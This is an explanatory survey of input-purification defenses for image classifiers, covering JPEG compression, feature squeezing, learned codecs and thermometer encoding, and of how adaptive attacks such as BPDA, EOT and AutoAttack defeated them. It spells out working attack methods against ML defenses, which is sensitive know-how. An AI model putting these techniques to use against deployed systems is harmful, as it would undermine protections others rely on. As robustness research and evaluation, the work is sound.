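# Input transformation and purification defenses for image classifiers, from JPEG compression to diffusion models

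## How small image changes fool a classifier, and how an attacker gets past a filter

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong, often in a way that people cannot see. Input transformation and purification defenses leave the classifier as it is and try to undo the change by cleaning the image first. The cleaning step may compress the image, round its colors, shift it at random or redraw it with a generative model (a network trained to produce realistic images). Many of these defenses were reported with impressive results, but most of those results got worse once someone attacked the cleaning step and the classifier together.

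The term "adversarial example" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. The paper also reported that the same altered images often fooled other networks, including ones trained on different pictures.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a common intuition for why small changes can fool a classifier. If a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can raise each value by a tiny amount ε where the weight is positive and lower it by ε where the weight is negative. The sum then rises by ε times the number of values times the average size of the weights. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so changing each by 3% of its range moves the sum about as far as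 switching 92 of them from fully dark to fully bright. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, a well-known network, gave to a photograph by moving each value by the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because its ups and downs cancel. An adversarial perturbation is instead matched to the model's weights, so a filter designed for random noise may not remove it.

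### Budgets, scores and what the attacker knows

Nearly all the results in this field come from two image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as truck and airplane. ImageNet, in its usual version, has over a million photographs in a thousand classes, which classifiers process at a few hundred pixels a side.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. The ℓ∞ measure limits the change to each pixel value separately. Image files ordinarily store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each number by up to eight steps. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Some papers write this budget as 0.031. The ℓ2 measure limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with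 pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change only one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over two steps each. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses the now customary budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet.

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly when nobody attacks it. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly for every perturbation inside the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation, and Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Papers instead report accuracy under a particular attack, which is only an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack can lower it. A high reported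 accuracy can therefore result from either a strong defense or a weak attack, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

Evaluators usually give the attacker white-box access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as knowing the network's architecture and weights and how the defense works. If the defense uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values it will draw at test time.

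That knowledge matters only if the attacker uses it. An oblivious attack targets the bare classifier as though no defense existed, while an adaptive attack takes the defense into account from the start. Carlini and Wagner (2017) compared the two in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. One defense they tested, a network trained to flag adversarial images of handwritten digits, caught 98.5% of the oblivious attacks. When they ran the same attack algorithm on the defended network, it succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger on average.

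### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

The workhorse of white-box attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xᵢ), y) ) )

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, f is the classifier, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier does worse on y. The gradient ∇ₓL contains one slope for each pixel value, which is how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Taking the sign keeps the direction of each slope and discards its size, so every value with a nonzero slope moves by the step size α. If a value has left the budget or the range of valid colors, Proj then clips it back to the edge. With steps of 2/255 and a budget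 of 8/255, the red value of 120 goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and stays at 128 for as long as its slope is positive. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker rescales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and Proj shrinks the whole perturbation when it grows too long. Attackers usually begin at a random point inside the budget, and often repeat the run from several such points.

PGD needs tuning, and bad tuning makes a defense look stronger than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which needs no manual tuning. It combines four attacks and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual cross-entropy loss and the other a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest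 change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that help. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model classified 89.48% of the test images correctly under the cross-entropy version of PGD but none under the other version.

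### Why clean the input at all

The main alternative to input cleaning is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right labels for the attacked images. It withstands strong attacks better than any other defense of its kind, but it takes a lot of computing time and lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. The 98 models on that leaderboard lose an average of 12 points of clean accuracy. Athalye and colleagues also noted that training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives only limited protection against perturbations bounded by other measures.

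A preprocessor g seems to avoid all of this. The owner puts g in front of a trained classifier f without retraining anything. The cleaning step is also not specific to one attack. JPEG compression, for example, is the same operation whichever algorithm produced the perturbation.

The trouble is that the two together, f(g(x)), are also a classifier. An image goes in and a label comes out. This combined classifier can have adversarial examples of its own, in general different ones from those of f, and an attacker who knows g can search for them directly. When g wipes out a perturbation that somebody computed against f, the only thing established is that this perturbation was not an adversarial example for f(g(x)). Others may exist. (Whether any g could rule them out is a mathematical question of its own.)

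If g is smooth, the attacker can run PGD as before, using the gradient of the loss through both the filter and the classifier. By the chain rule, this gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the cleaned image, multiplied by the derivative of the cleaned image with respect to the original. Automatic differentiation computes both. Athalye and colleagues observed that this is often enough to defeat the defense.

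### Masked gradients

Many preprocessors have no usable gradient, however, so PGD stalls when an attacker runs it through them. Measured robust accuracy is then high even though adversarial examples still exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this problem gradient masking and demonstrated a way around it. The attacker sends images to the target, trains a substitute model on the labels it returns, computes adversarial examples on the substitute and tries them on the target. After 800 queries to a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, examples from a logistic regression substitute, a simple linear model, fooled it 96.19% of the time at a generous perturbation budget of 0.3. Examples from a neural network substitute fooled it 87.44% of the time. Defensive distillation, a training method that flattens the gradient around the training images, withstood a one-step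 gradient attack on the network itself but failed against examples from a substitute.

Athalye and colleagues identified three ways a defense makes gradients useless, and found that seven of the nine defenses they examined relied on at least one. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because an operation in the defense has no proper derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defense draws random numbers, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients become extremely small or large because the defense passes the image through many rounds of computation, each using the output of the last.

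All of this can happen without the designers intending it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) likens it to reward hacking, because the model learns to weaken particular attacks instead of becoming robust. Something is wrong if an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, or if a single large step beats many small ones. An attack that can change the image without limit should bring accuracy to zero, since it could swap in a picture of something else. If it doesn't, the attack is failing for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

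### BPDA: a stand-in for the missing slope

Suppose g rounds each pixel value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels, which on the 0-to-255 scale are about 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255. Values of 119, 120 and 121 all become 109. Because the output stays the same when the input changes slightly, the derivative of g is zero everywhere except at the seven points where the output jumps and no derivative exists. The chain rule multiplies the slope of the loss by this zero. PGD then takes the sign of the result, which is also zero, and leaves the pixel unchanged.

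Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, uses the real rounding in the forward pass and replaces it with a differentiable function in the backward pass. Since rounding returns a value close to its input, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. If a pixel of 120 is rounded to 109, and the classifier's loss would rise if the rounded pixel were brighter, BPDA applies that slope unchanged to the original pixel, and the attacker raises it to 122. The rounded value is still 109. The attacker computes the slope again and, if changes to the other pixels have not altered its sign, continues to 124, 126 and 128. The boundary between the two levels is 127.5, so at 128 the rounded value becomes 146, and a change of 8 in the original pixel has changed the classifier's input by more than 36.

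The slope borrowed from the identity was wrong at every point, because the staircase is flat at each one. But overall the staircase rises one unit for each unit of distance, so the identity matches its average slope. The attack needs more steps because each one is a little off. The identity should replace g only on the backward pass. Using it in both directions removes g from the calculation and leaves an oblivious attack on f.

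Rounding stops some of the attack. A pixel at 109 is 18 steps from the nearest boundary, so changing it by eight steps doesn't alter what the classifier receives. If pixel values were evenly spread, about 44% of them would be close enough to a boundary for such a change to push them across it. The filter magnifies the attacker's change on these pixels and erases it on the rest. Every forward pass uses the real rounding, so the attack accounts for both effects. For operations that are less like the identity function, BPDA needs a closer approximation, which can be any differentiable function with similar outputs.

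### EOT: averaging over the defense's randomness

Now suppose g shifts the image at random each time it runs, by up to two pixels left or right and up to two pixels up or down, which gives 25 possible positions. An attacker who computes the gradient for one position tailors the perturbation to it, but the defense will use a different position 24 times out of 25.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) aims at the average loss over all the draws. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker samples n shifts t₁ to tₙ, computes a gradient through each and follows the mean:

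(1/n) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(tₖ(x)), y)

Suppose the slopes of the loss for one pixel under four shifts are +4, −1, −2 and −3. An attacker who used only the first shift would brighten the pixel. The mean is −0.5, so EOT darkens it, which raises the loss under three of the four shifts. Averaging tends to favor changes that help under most shifts over those that help under only one. With 25 possible shifts, the attacker could average over all of them, but richer kinds of randomness require sampling. Averaging n gradients takes n times as much computation per step. For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step in AutoAttack's PGD.

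Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make images and objects that would fool a classifier from any viewpoint, rather than to beat defenses. They altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each toward a randomly chosen wrong label, and tested each one under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness change and noise. On average, the classifier returned the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time. It also labeled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, which is probably the best argument for random defenses.

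The two tools are easy to combine. If a preprocessor is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker runs it forward many times, replaces it with a differentiable approximation on each backward pass, and averages the resulting gradients.

### No standard test for a filter

These defenses lack a routine test. Croce and colleagues barred models from RobustBench if they have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimization loop while classifying. They reasoned that such features mostly make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standardized attack handles them reliably. The ban covers both rounding and random shifting. Somebody therefore has to design an attack for each new filter by hand, and the filter's inventors are not always the best people to do it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues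 attacked thirteen published defenses, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. They advised including the preprocessing in the attack whenever possible.

Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but this is less true now. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark in which AI agents try to break published defenses, the strongest group of agents broke 87% of the defenses written up as homework-style exercises and 37% of those in their original research code.

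## JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction

JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding detail that people barely see. Adversarial perturbations are also barely visible, so several groups hoped that JPEG would remove them. Others hoped for the same from bit-depth reduction, which cuts the number of shades a pixel can take. Both filters are fast, need no training and come with almost any image software. Both work by rounding, which explains much of their early success and how attackers later got past them.

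### How JPEG rounds an image

A JPEG encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two color channels. It usually shrinks the color channels, because the eye is less sensitive to fine detail in color. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat patch (the block's average brightness) to something close to a fine checkerboard. Running the transform backward returns the original pixels.

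The encoder then divides each coefficient by a number from a quantization table and rounds the result to a whole number, which loses information. The decoder later multiplies the rounded value by the same number. The table generally has larger numbers for finer patterns, so these lose the most detail, and many of their coefficients become zero. A quality setting from 1 to 100 scales the whole table, and lower quality means coarser rounding.

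Suppose a coefficient is 23 and its step in the table is 10. Dividing gives 2.3, which rounds to 2, and the decoder restores 20. If an attacker raises the coefficient by 1, to 24, the decoder still restores 20, so the change disappears. If the attacker raises it by 3, to 26, the quotient rounds to 3 and the decoder restores 30, so the classifier receives a change of 10.

Small pixel changes can cross such a boundary because each wave pattern covers all 64 pixels, so the changes add up. An attacker who shifts every pixel in a block by 1 out of 255, up or down to match one pattern, changes that pattern's coefficient by between 6.5 and 8. A perturbation of the same size spread evenly over all the patterns changes each coefficient by only about 1. JPEG is therefore good at removing a small perturbation that isn't tailored to its quantization table, but much less good at removing one concentrated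 on the coefficients that matter.

### Results against attackers who ignored the filter

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, noted that most image collections consist of JPEG files, so the natural images in them lie within the set of images that JPEG can produce. A perturbation almost certainly pushes an image out of this set, and compressing the image again might push it back. They attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, and then compressed the results at quality 75.

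OverFeat classified 58% of the clean images correctly. A perturbation of 1/255 reduced accuracy to 23%, and JPEG compression raised it to 48%. At 5/255 JPEG raised accuracy only from 11% to 26%, and at 10/255 from 9% to 17%. Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of the same size would help. They took the change JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled it randomly among the pixels and added the result to the attacked image. Accuracy at 1/255 then fell to 7%, so the recovery depended on where JPEG made its changes. They concluded that JPEG could not protect a classifier by itself, and said they did not yet understand why it worked on small perturbations.

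Heavier compression can remove larger perturbations, but it leaves artifacts that confuse the network. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by retraining the network on compressed images, which they called vaccination. They trained nine such networks, for quality settings from 100 down to 20, and had each one classify nine compressed copies of the image, for 81 votes in all. They tested the ensemble against FGSM and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that takes an image across the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble raised accuracy from 29.0% to 79.6% under FGSM (ε = 0.02) and from 27.4% to 82.7% under DeepFool. On German traffic signs, it raised accuracy from 41.0% to 73.4% under FGSM (ε = 0.08) and from 68.2% to 91.7% under DeepFool. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly on both datasets. However, they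 computed the attacks on the original network, with no compression in front of it.

The same group applied the idea to ImageNet and added randomness in *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018). The filter compresses each 8-by-8 block at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four networks, each retrained at one of these qualities, then vote on the label. Compared with an undefended ResNet-50, SHIELD lowered clean accuracy from 75.6% to 72.1%. It raised accuracy from 10.3% to 71.9% under Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, from 9.8% to 71.9% under DeepFool, and from 7.5% to 65.6% under an iterated version of FGSM with ε of 4/255.

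The results against the first two attacks are less impressive because plain JPEG at quality 100, which hardly changes an image, already restored accuracy to 74.4% under both. As configured here, these attacks search for the smallest perturbation that moves an image across the undefended classifier's decision boundary, so almost any disturbance moves it back. The iterated FGSM attack moves images further past the boundary, and SHIELD did better against it than plain JPEG, which reached at most 62.5%. But none of these attackers knew about the JPEG compression. Das and colleagues argued that its rounding step would make it hard for an attacker who did know to compute useful gradients.

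### A JPEG with slopes

Rounding is the only real obstacle to differentiating through JPEG compression, because the color conversion, the cosine transform and the multiplications by the quantization table are all linear. Richard Shin and Dawn Song showed in 2017 how to get around it. According to Das and colleagues, their method replaces the rounding with a differentiable approximation and optimizes the perturbation over several compression qualities at once, so that it still works at whichever quality the defender picks. Das and colleagues thought it unclear whether the method would work against SHIELD's extra randomness.

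One suitable approximation of rounding is round(u) + (u − round(u))³. For the coefficient of 23 with a step of 10, u is 2.3. True rounding gives 2 with a slope of zero, while the approximation gives 2.027 with a slope of 0.27, which is enough to give PGD a direction for its update.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of how plain JPEG holds up against attacks that account for it. The study put JPEG in front of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and tested several attacks, each with a budget of 4/255. Clean accuracy was 70.3%. An oblivious PGD attack, computed on the bare classifier without JPEG, left 65.7%, which would make JPEG look like a very good defense. BPDA left 18.7% when it approximated JPEG with the identity function and 5.2% when it used a neural network trained to imitate JPEG. Ten steps of PGD through a differentiable JPEG left 8.7%, and 400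 steps left 0.26% on a sample of 5,000 images.

Compressing the image repeatedly does not help either. Räber and colleagues ran 50 rounds of JPEG in a row and measured 67.9% accuracy at 8/255 when the attacker computed gradients through all 50. But the extra rounds had mostly degraded the gradients, and accuracy fell to 7.1% when the attacker prepared the images against a single round and then submitted them to all 50.

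### SHIELD under attack

Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) answered the open question about SHIELD in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. Five of the six had worked on the original. They used Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG. To handle the random block qualities, they compressed the whole image at each of the four qualities and averaged the results, which is a simple form of EOT. They also replaced the majority vote, which has no useful gradient, with the average of the four networks' logits.

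They ran 20 steps of targeted PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, and they chose the one to which the ensemble assigned the lowest probability, which should be the hardest to reach.

| What the attacker knows | SHIELD's accuracy | Attacker gets the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 63.3% | – |
| Network architecture only | 38.1% | 0% |
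| Architecture and defense, but no weights | 21.4% | 0% |
| Everything except the random draws | 1.7% | 64.3% |

An attacker who knew the weights of just one of the four networks could reduce accuracy to 20.3% on average. Cornelius and colleagues suspected that the networks were too alike because all four had started from the same trained model. Training them from scratch gave the attacker less control over which wrong label came out, lowering the targeted success rate from 64.3% to 48.9%, but accuracy was still only 2.2%.

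The 1.7% is not directly comparable with the 65.6% that SHIELD first reported, because it was measured at a budget four times as large. At this larger budget, an attacker who knew nothing of the defense reduced accuracy to 38.1%. Knowing the system accounts for the further drop to 1.7%.

The original evaluation also credited compression with some protection that came from accidental cropping. Cornelius noticed that adversarial images worked on one implementation of SHIELD but failed on the released one. The released code cropped each image to its center during testing, a step meant only for training, and the original attacks had not allowed for it. Further experiments showed that the cropping contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported robustness.

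### Feature squeezing

Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values directly. To reduce an image to i bits per channel, with values running from 0 to 1, the filter multiplies each value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds it and divides by the same number. One bit leaves only black and white, which suits MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of handwritten digits that are already nearly black and white. A pixel at 0.1 still rounds to black if an attacker raises it by 0.3. Photographs have many pixels near a rounding boundary and lose more information.

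Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) studied bit-depth reduction and two kinds of smoothing in *Feature Squeezing*. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, and a non-local means filter averages similar patches across a wider area. On CIFAR-10, reducing the images to four bits raised accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner ℓ2 attack from 0% to 84% and lowered clean accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.1%.

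Even so, Xu and colleagues advised against using such a filter alone, because an attacker could submit an image in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see plain gray, but one-bit rounding would turn the image into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

They used the filters to detect attacks instead. Their system classifies the original image x and a squeezed version s(x), and compares the two lists of class probabilities:

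score = max over squeezers s of ‖f(x) − f(s(x))‖₁

The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two predictions' class probabilities. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if each assigns all its probability to a different class. Squeezing should barely change the prediction for a clean image but should noticeably change it for an adversarial one. The system rejects an image if its score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set this threshold so that no more than 5% of the clean images used for tuning would be rejected.

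With the best combination of squeezers, the detector caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. It wrongly rejected 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3% of clean test images. The detection rates pool up to eleven attacks, all oblivious, meaning that they made no attempt to evade the detector. Rates for some individual attacks were much lower. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught only 21% of the successful FGSM examples, which had a perturbation of about 4/255, and 55% of those from an iterated version at about 2/255. Both perturbations are well below the now customary 8/255. Xu and colleagues suspected that these cruder attacks make changes too large for the squeezers to undo.

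### Getting past the detector

The detector checks only whether two predictions disagree, so an attacker can evade it with an image that the classifier gets wrong both before and after squeezing.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defenses combine into a strong one. Two of the three combinations they tested had components designed to work together, and the third joined three independent defenses. An adaptive attacker beat every combination and every component with low distortion. Against feature squeezing, the attack added the detector's score to the loss as a penalty, to find images that were misclassified but not flagged by the detector. Bit-depth reduction has no gradient, so He and colleagues restarted the search several times from random points so that one of the results might remain adversarial after rounding. Xu and colleagues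 cite a success rate of 100% for this attack.

Xu and colleagues also reran the attack on their own MNIST detector, which had a different network and a threshold about a hundred times stricter. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted, 44% when the target was the next digit and 24% when it was the least likely digit. The perturbations changed the most-altered pixel by an average of 0.79 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, and some images no longer looked like digits. When Xu and colleagues clipped the perturbations to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate was 1% without a target and 0% with one.

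That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the perturbations were clipped after the search finished, whereas an attacker who knew the limit would search within it. The search also had no gradient through the rounding, because BPDA did not exist yet. A further test with a random rounding cutoff fits the usual pattern for randomized defenses. The random cutoff lowered the untargeted success rate from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who optimized over three cutoffs together raised it back to 46.5%, though with still larger perturbations.

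Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, found that an attacker can evade the detector without taking it into account. They raised the confidence setting of existing attacks so that the attacks continued until the wrong class led by a wide margin. An image misclassified by a wide margin tends to stay in the wrong class after squeezing, so the predictions before and after squeezing agree. They tested 100 images from each collection against the same detector designs and thresholds.

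On CIFAR-10, the Carlini and Wagner attack at its lowest confidence setting evaded the detector on 32% of images, with an average ℓ2 distortion of 0.27. A higher setting raised the rate to 96%, with a distortion of 1.42, and the highest raised it to 100%, with 2.83. The usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5, so the distortion at 96% was about three times the limit. Sharma and Chen judged that the images still looked nearly unchanged. Iterated FGSM evaded the detector every time, and its largest change to any pixel averaged 0.07, or about 18/255. On MNIST the same method needed changes of 0.9, which clearly spoil the image. An attack that favors changing fewer pixels evaded the detector on 97% of MNIST images, but it also changed some pixels by almost the full range.

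The detector was much more robust on digits than on color images. This is probably due more to MNIST than to the method, since one-bit rounding leaves an almost black-and-white image nearly intact and gives an attacker few pixels to exploit.

### Codecs that invent detail

A codec is a program that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A learned codec does both with neural networks, and its designers can choose what kind of error it makes. Distortion measures how far a reconstruction is from its own original. Realism measures how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images, whether or not each one matches its original. Training minimizes

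rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

where the rate is the number of bits in the compressed file, and λ and β set the priorities. A codec trained only for low distortion tends to blur the leaves on a tree, while one trained for realism draws plausible new leaves.

Räber and colleagues asked whether realism makes a codec harder to attack. They tested JPEG and five learned codecs. Hyperprior and ELIC aim for low distortion, HiFiC is a more realistic relative of Hyperprior, and MRIC and CRDR have an adjustable realism setting. They attacked most of the codecs in four ways: with PGD through the codec, with BPDA using the identity, with BPDA using a network trained to imitate the codec, and with an attack that ignored the classifier and tried to maximize the codec's distortion of the image. For the adjustable codecs, they also computed gradients at one realism setting and attacked the codec at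 another. They attacked MRIC only with PGD, using either the same realism setting or different ones. The table gives ResNet-50 accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255.

| Codec | Clean | Oblivious attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 51.0% | 26.7% |
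| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. PGD using the codec's own gradient left accuracy at 78.8%, no lower than without an attack. Replacing that gradient with random numbers was equally ineffective, so the real gradient carried no information. When PGD used the imitation network's gradient instead, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

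Most of these attacks ran for only ten steps, so Räber and colleagues ran PGD for longer against CRDR. At the high-realism setting, accuracy fell from 36.1% after 10 steps to 23.3% after 50, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400, so it seemed to be leveling off. At the low-realism setting, it ended at 7.7%. With a budget of 16/255 and 400 steps, accuracy at the high-realism setting was 1.3%, so it falls toward zero at large budgets, as it should.

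They offer two reasons why realism might help. A realistic reconstruction resembles the images the classifier trained on, while compression artifacts are unfamiliar and easily lead it to make errors. The invented detail may also mask what remains of the perturbation. Some of the gap arises because accuracy on clean images is already much lower with the low-realism version of CRDR. But that can't explain all of it, since after 400 steps the realistic version kept 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism version only 17%.

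There is fairly good evidence that increasing realism within one codec makes PGD attacks harder, but weaker evidence that realism helps across codecs. ELIC, which is not trained for realism, did better at this budget than HiFiC, which is, so something else about a codec's design must matter too.

Some evidence also suggests that 19% is too high. At 16/255, BPDA with the imitation network left the realistic CRDR at 8.0%, while ten steps of PGD with the true gradient left it at 13.9%, so the true gradient did not produce the strongest attack. Räber and colleagues acknowledge that some gradient masking remains. Their 400-step runs used only the true gradient and the cross-entropy loss, which Croce and Hein's work on AutoAttack had shown can make a defense look much more robust than it is. They also did not repeat the experiments with different random seeds, and they left out codecs built on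 diffusion models, the most realistic kind, because of the computation required.

A result in their appendix may be more useful for choosing a defense. They placed CRDR in front of eleven of the top ImageNet models on RobustBench, which had between 58% and 71% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 without it. Adding CRDR lowered every model's accuracy under attack by four to six percentage points and also reduced its accuracy on clean images.

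## Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding also sorts pixel values into a few levels, but its designers did not expect the rounding itself to help much. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy et al., 2018) starts from the idea, proposed in 2014 by coauthor Ian Goodfellow, that neural networks are easy to fool because they respond too linearly to their inputs. To try to make the response less linear, the method gives the network each pixel value as a row of bits instead of a number.

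Unlike JPEG compression, thermometer encoding requires the owner to retrain the classifier, because the first layer has to accept more inputs.

### From a number to a row of bits

For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, and l evenly spaced levels, the encoding τ(x) has l bits:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

With ten levels, a pixel of 0.37 exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 but not 0.4, so it becomes 1110000000. A pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The ones climb with brightness like the liquid in a thermometer. (Buckman and colleagues swapped the ones and zeros, which makes no difference to what a network can learn.)

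They also tried one-hot encoding, which marks only the level that contains the pixel, so 0.37 becomes 0001000000. Any two different one-hot rows are equally far apart, so the encoding doesn't show that 0.37 is closer to 0.45 than to 0.95. Thermometer encoding preserves this order because two rows differ by one bit for each level boundary between their pixel values.

An ordinary first layer multiplies a pixel's value, such as 0.37, by a weight, so its response must change linearly with the pixel's brightness. With thermometer encoding, each bit has its own weight, and the layer adds up the weights of the bits that are on. Training can set these weights freely, so as a pixel gets brighter the response can stay flat, jump or reverse. In a 2017 workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding*, an adversarially trained MNIST network learned a response that was almost flat near black and near white.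 The additional weights made the CIFAR-10 network only 0.08% larger, so the increase in size can't explain the results.

### How little the encoding removes

Most of the experiments used 16 levels, so each level covers 16 whole-number values on the 0-to-255 scale, such as 16 to 31. A budget of 8/255 can move a pixel at 23 down to 15 or a pixel at 24 up to 32, and both moves cross into another level. Only the eight darkest values (0 to 7) and the eight lightest (248 to 255) are out of reach, because they have a border on only one side and are more than 8 away from it. The attacker can therefore change the code of 240 of the 256 values, or about 94% of pixels if their values are evenly spread, compared with 44% for the eight-level rounding described earlier.

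A pixel value can cross only one border at this budget, so the attacker chooses whether to flip one particular bit for each value. A CIFAR-10 image with evenly spread values has 2,880 such bits, which gives the attacker many options. Buckman and colleagues pointed out that an encoding with 256 levels would preserve the whole image and still change how the network responds to it, so they were not relying on information loss. High accuracy under attack would therefore have to come either from a better response or from an attack that failed to find the right bits to flip.

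### LS-PGA, an attack on bits

PGD can't run on the encoded network because the encoding has no useful gradient, so Buckman and colleagues designed a white-box attack called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). For each pixel value, it scores every level within the budget, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and feeds the network the weighted average of those levels' codes.

With ten levels and a budget of 8/255, a pixel of 0.37 can stay in its own level or rise to 0.401 and enter the next. Weights of 0.7 on its own level and 0.3 on the next give the row 1, 1, 1, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The loss has a gradient with respect to these weights, so the attack can raise the loss step by step by adjusting the scores that produce them. At the end, the attack picks the highest-scoring level for each pixel, which gives a valid encoded image.

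Adversarial training and testing both used LS-PGA, with seven steps on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained thermometer network kept 79.16% accuracy under LS-PGA at a budget of 0.031, and 89.88% on clean images. The best earlier figure under attack was the 50.0% that Mądry and colleagues reported for adversarial training on plain pixels. Even without adversarial training, the thermometer network kept 50.50%, while an ordinary network kept 1.66% under PGD.

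The gain on MNIST was much smaller. At a budget of 0.3, one-hot encoding raised accuracy from 93.20% to 94.30%. Thermometer encoding reached 94.02%, slightly less than the 94.23% from simply rounding the pixels. Without adversarial training, all of these networks fell to 0%.

In hindsight, the workshop tables for *Thermometer Encoding* contain several signs of gradient masking:

- On CIFAR-10, the one-step attack FGSM reduced the thermometer network without adversarial training to 48.50%, slightly lower than seven steps of LS-PGA did.
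- Adversarial examples computed on a different network, adversarially trained on plain pixels, reduced the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67.96%. They needed no access to the thermometer network, yet did more damage than LS-PGA.
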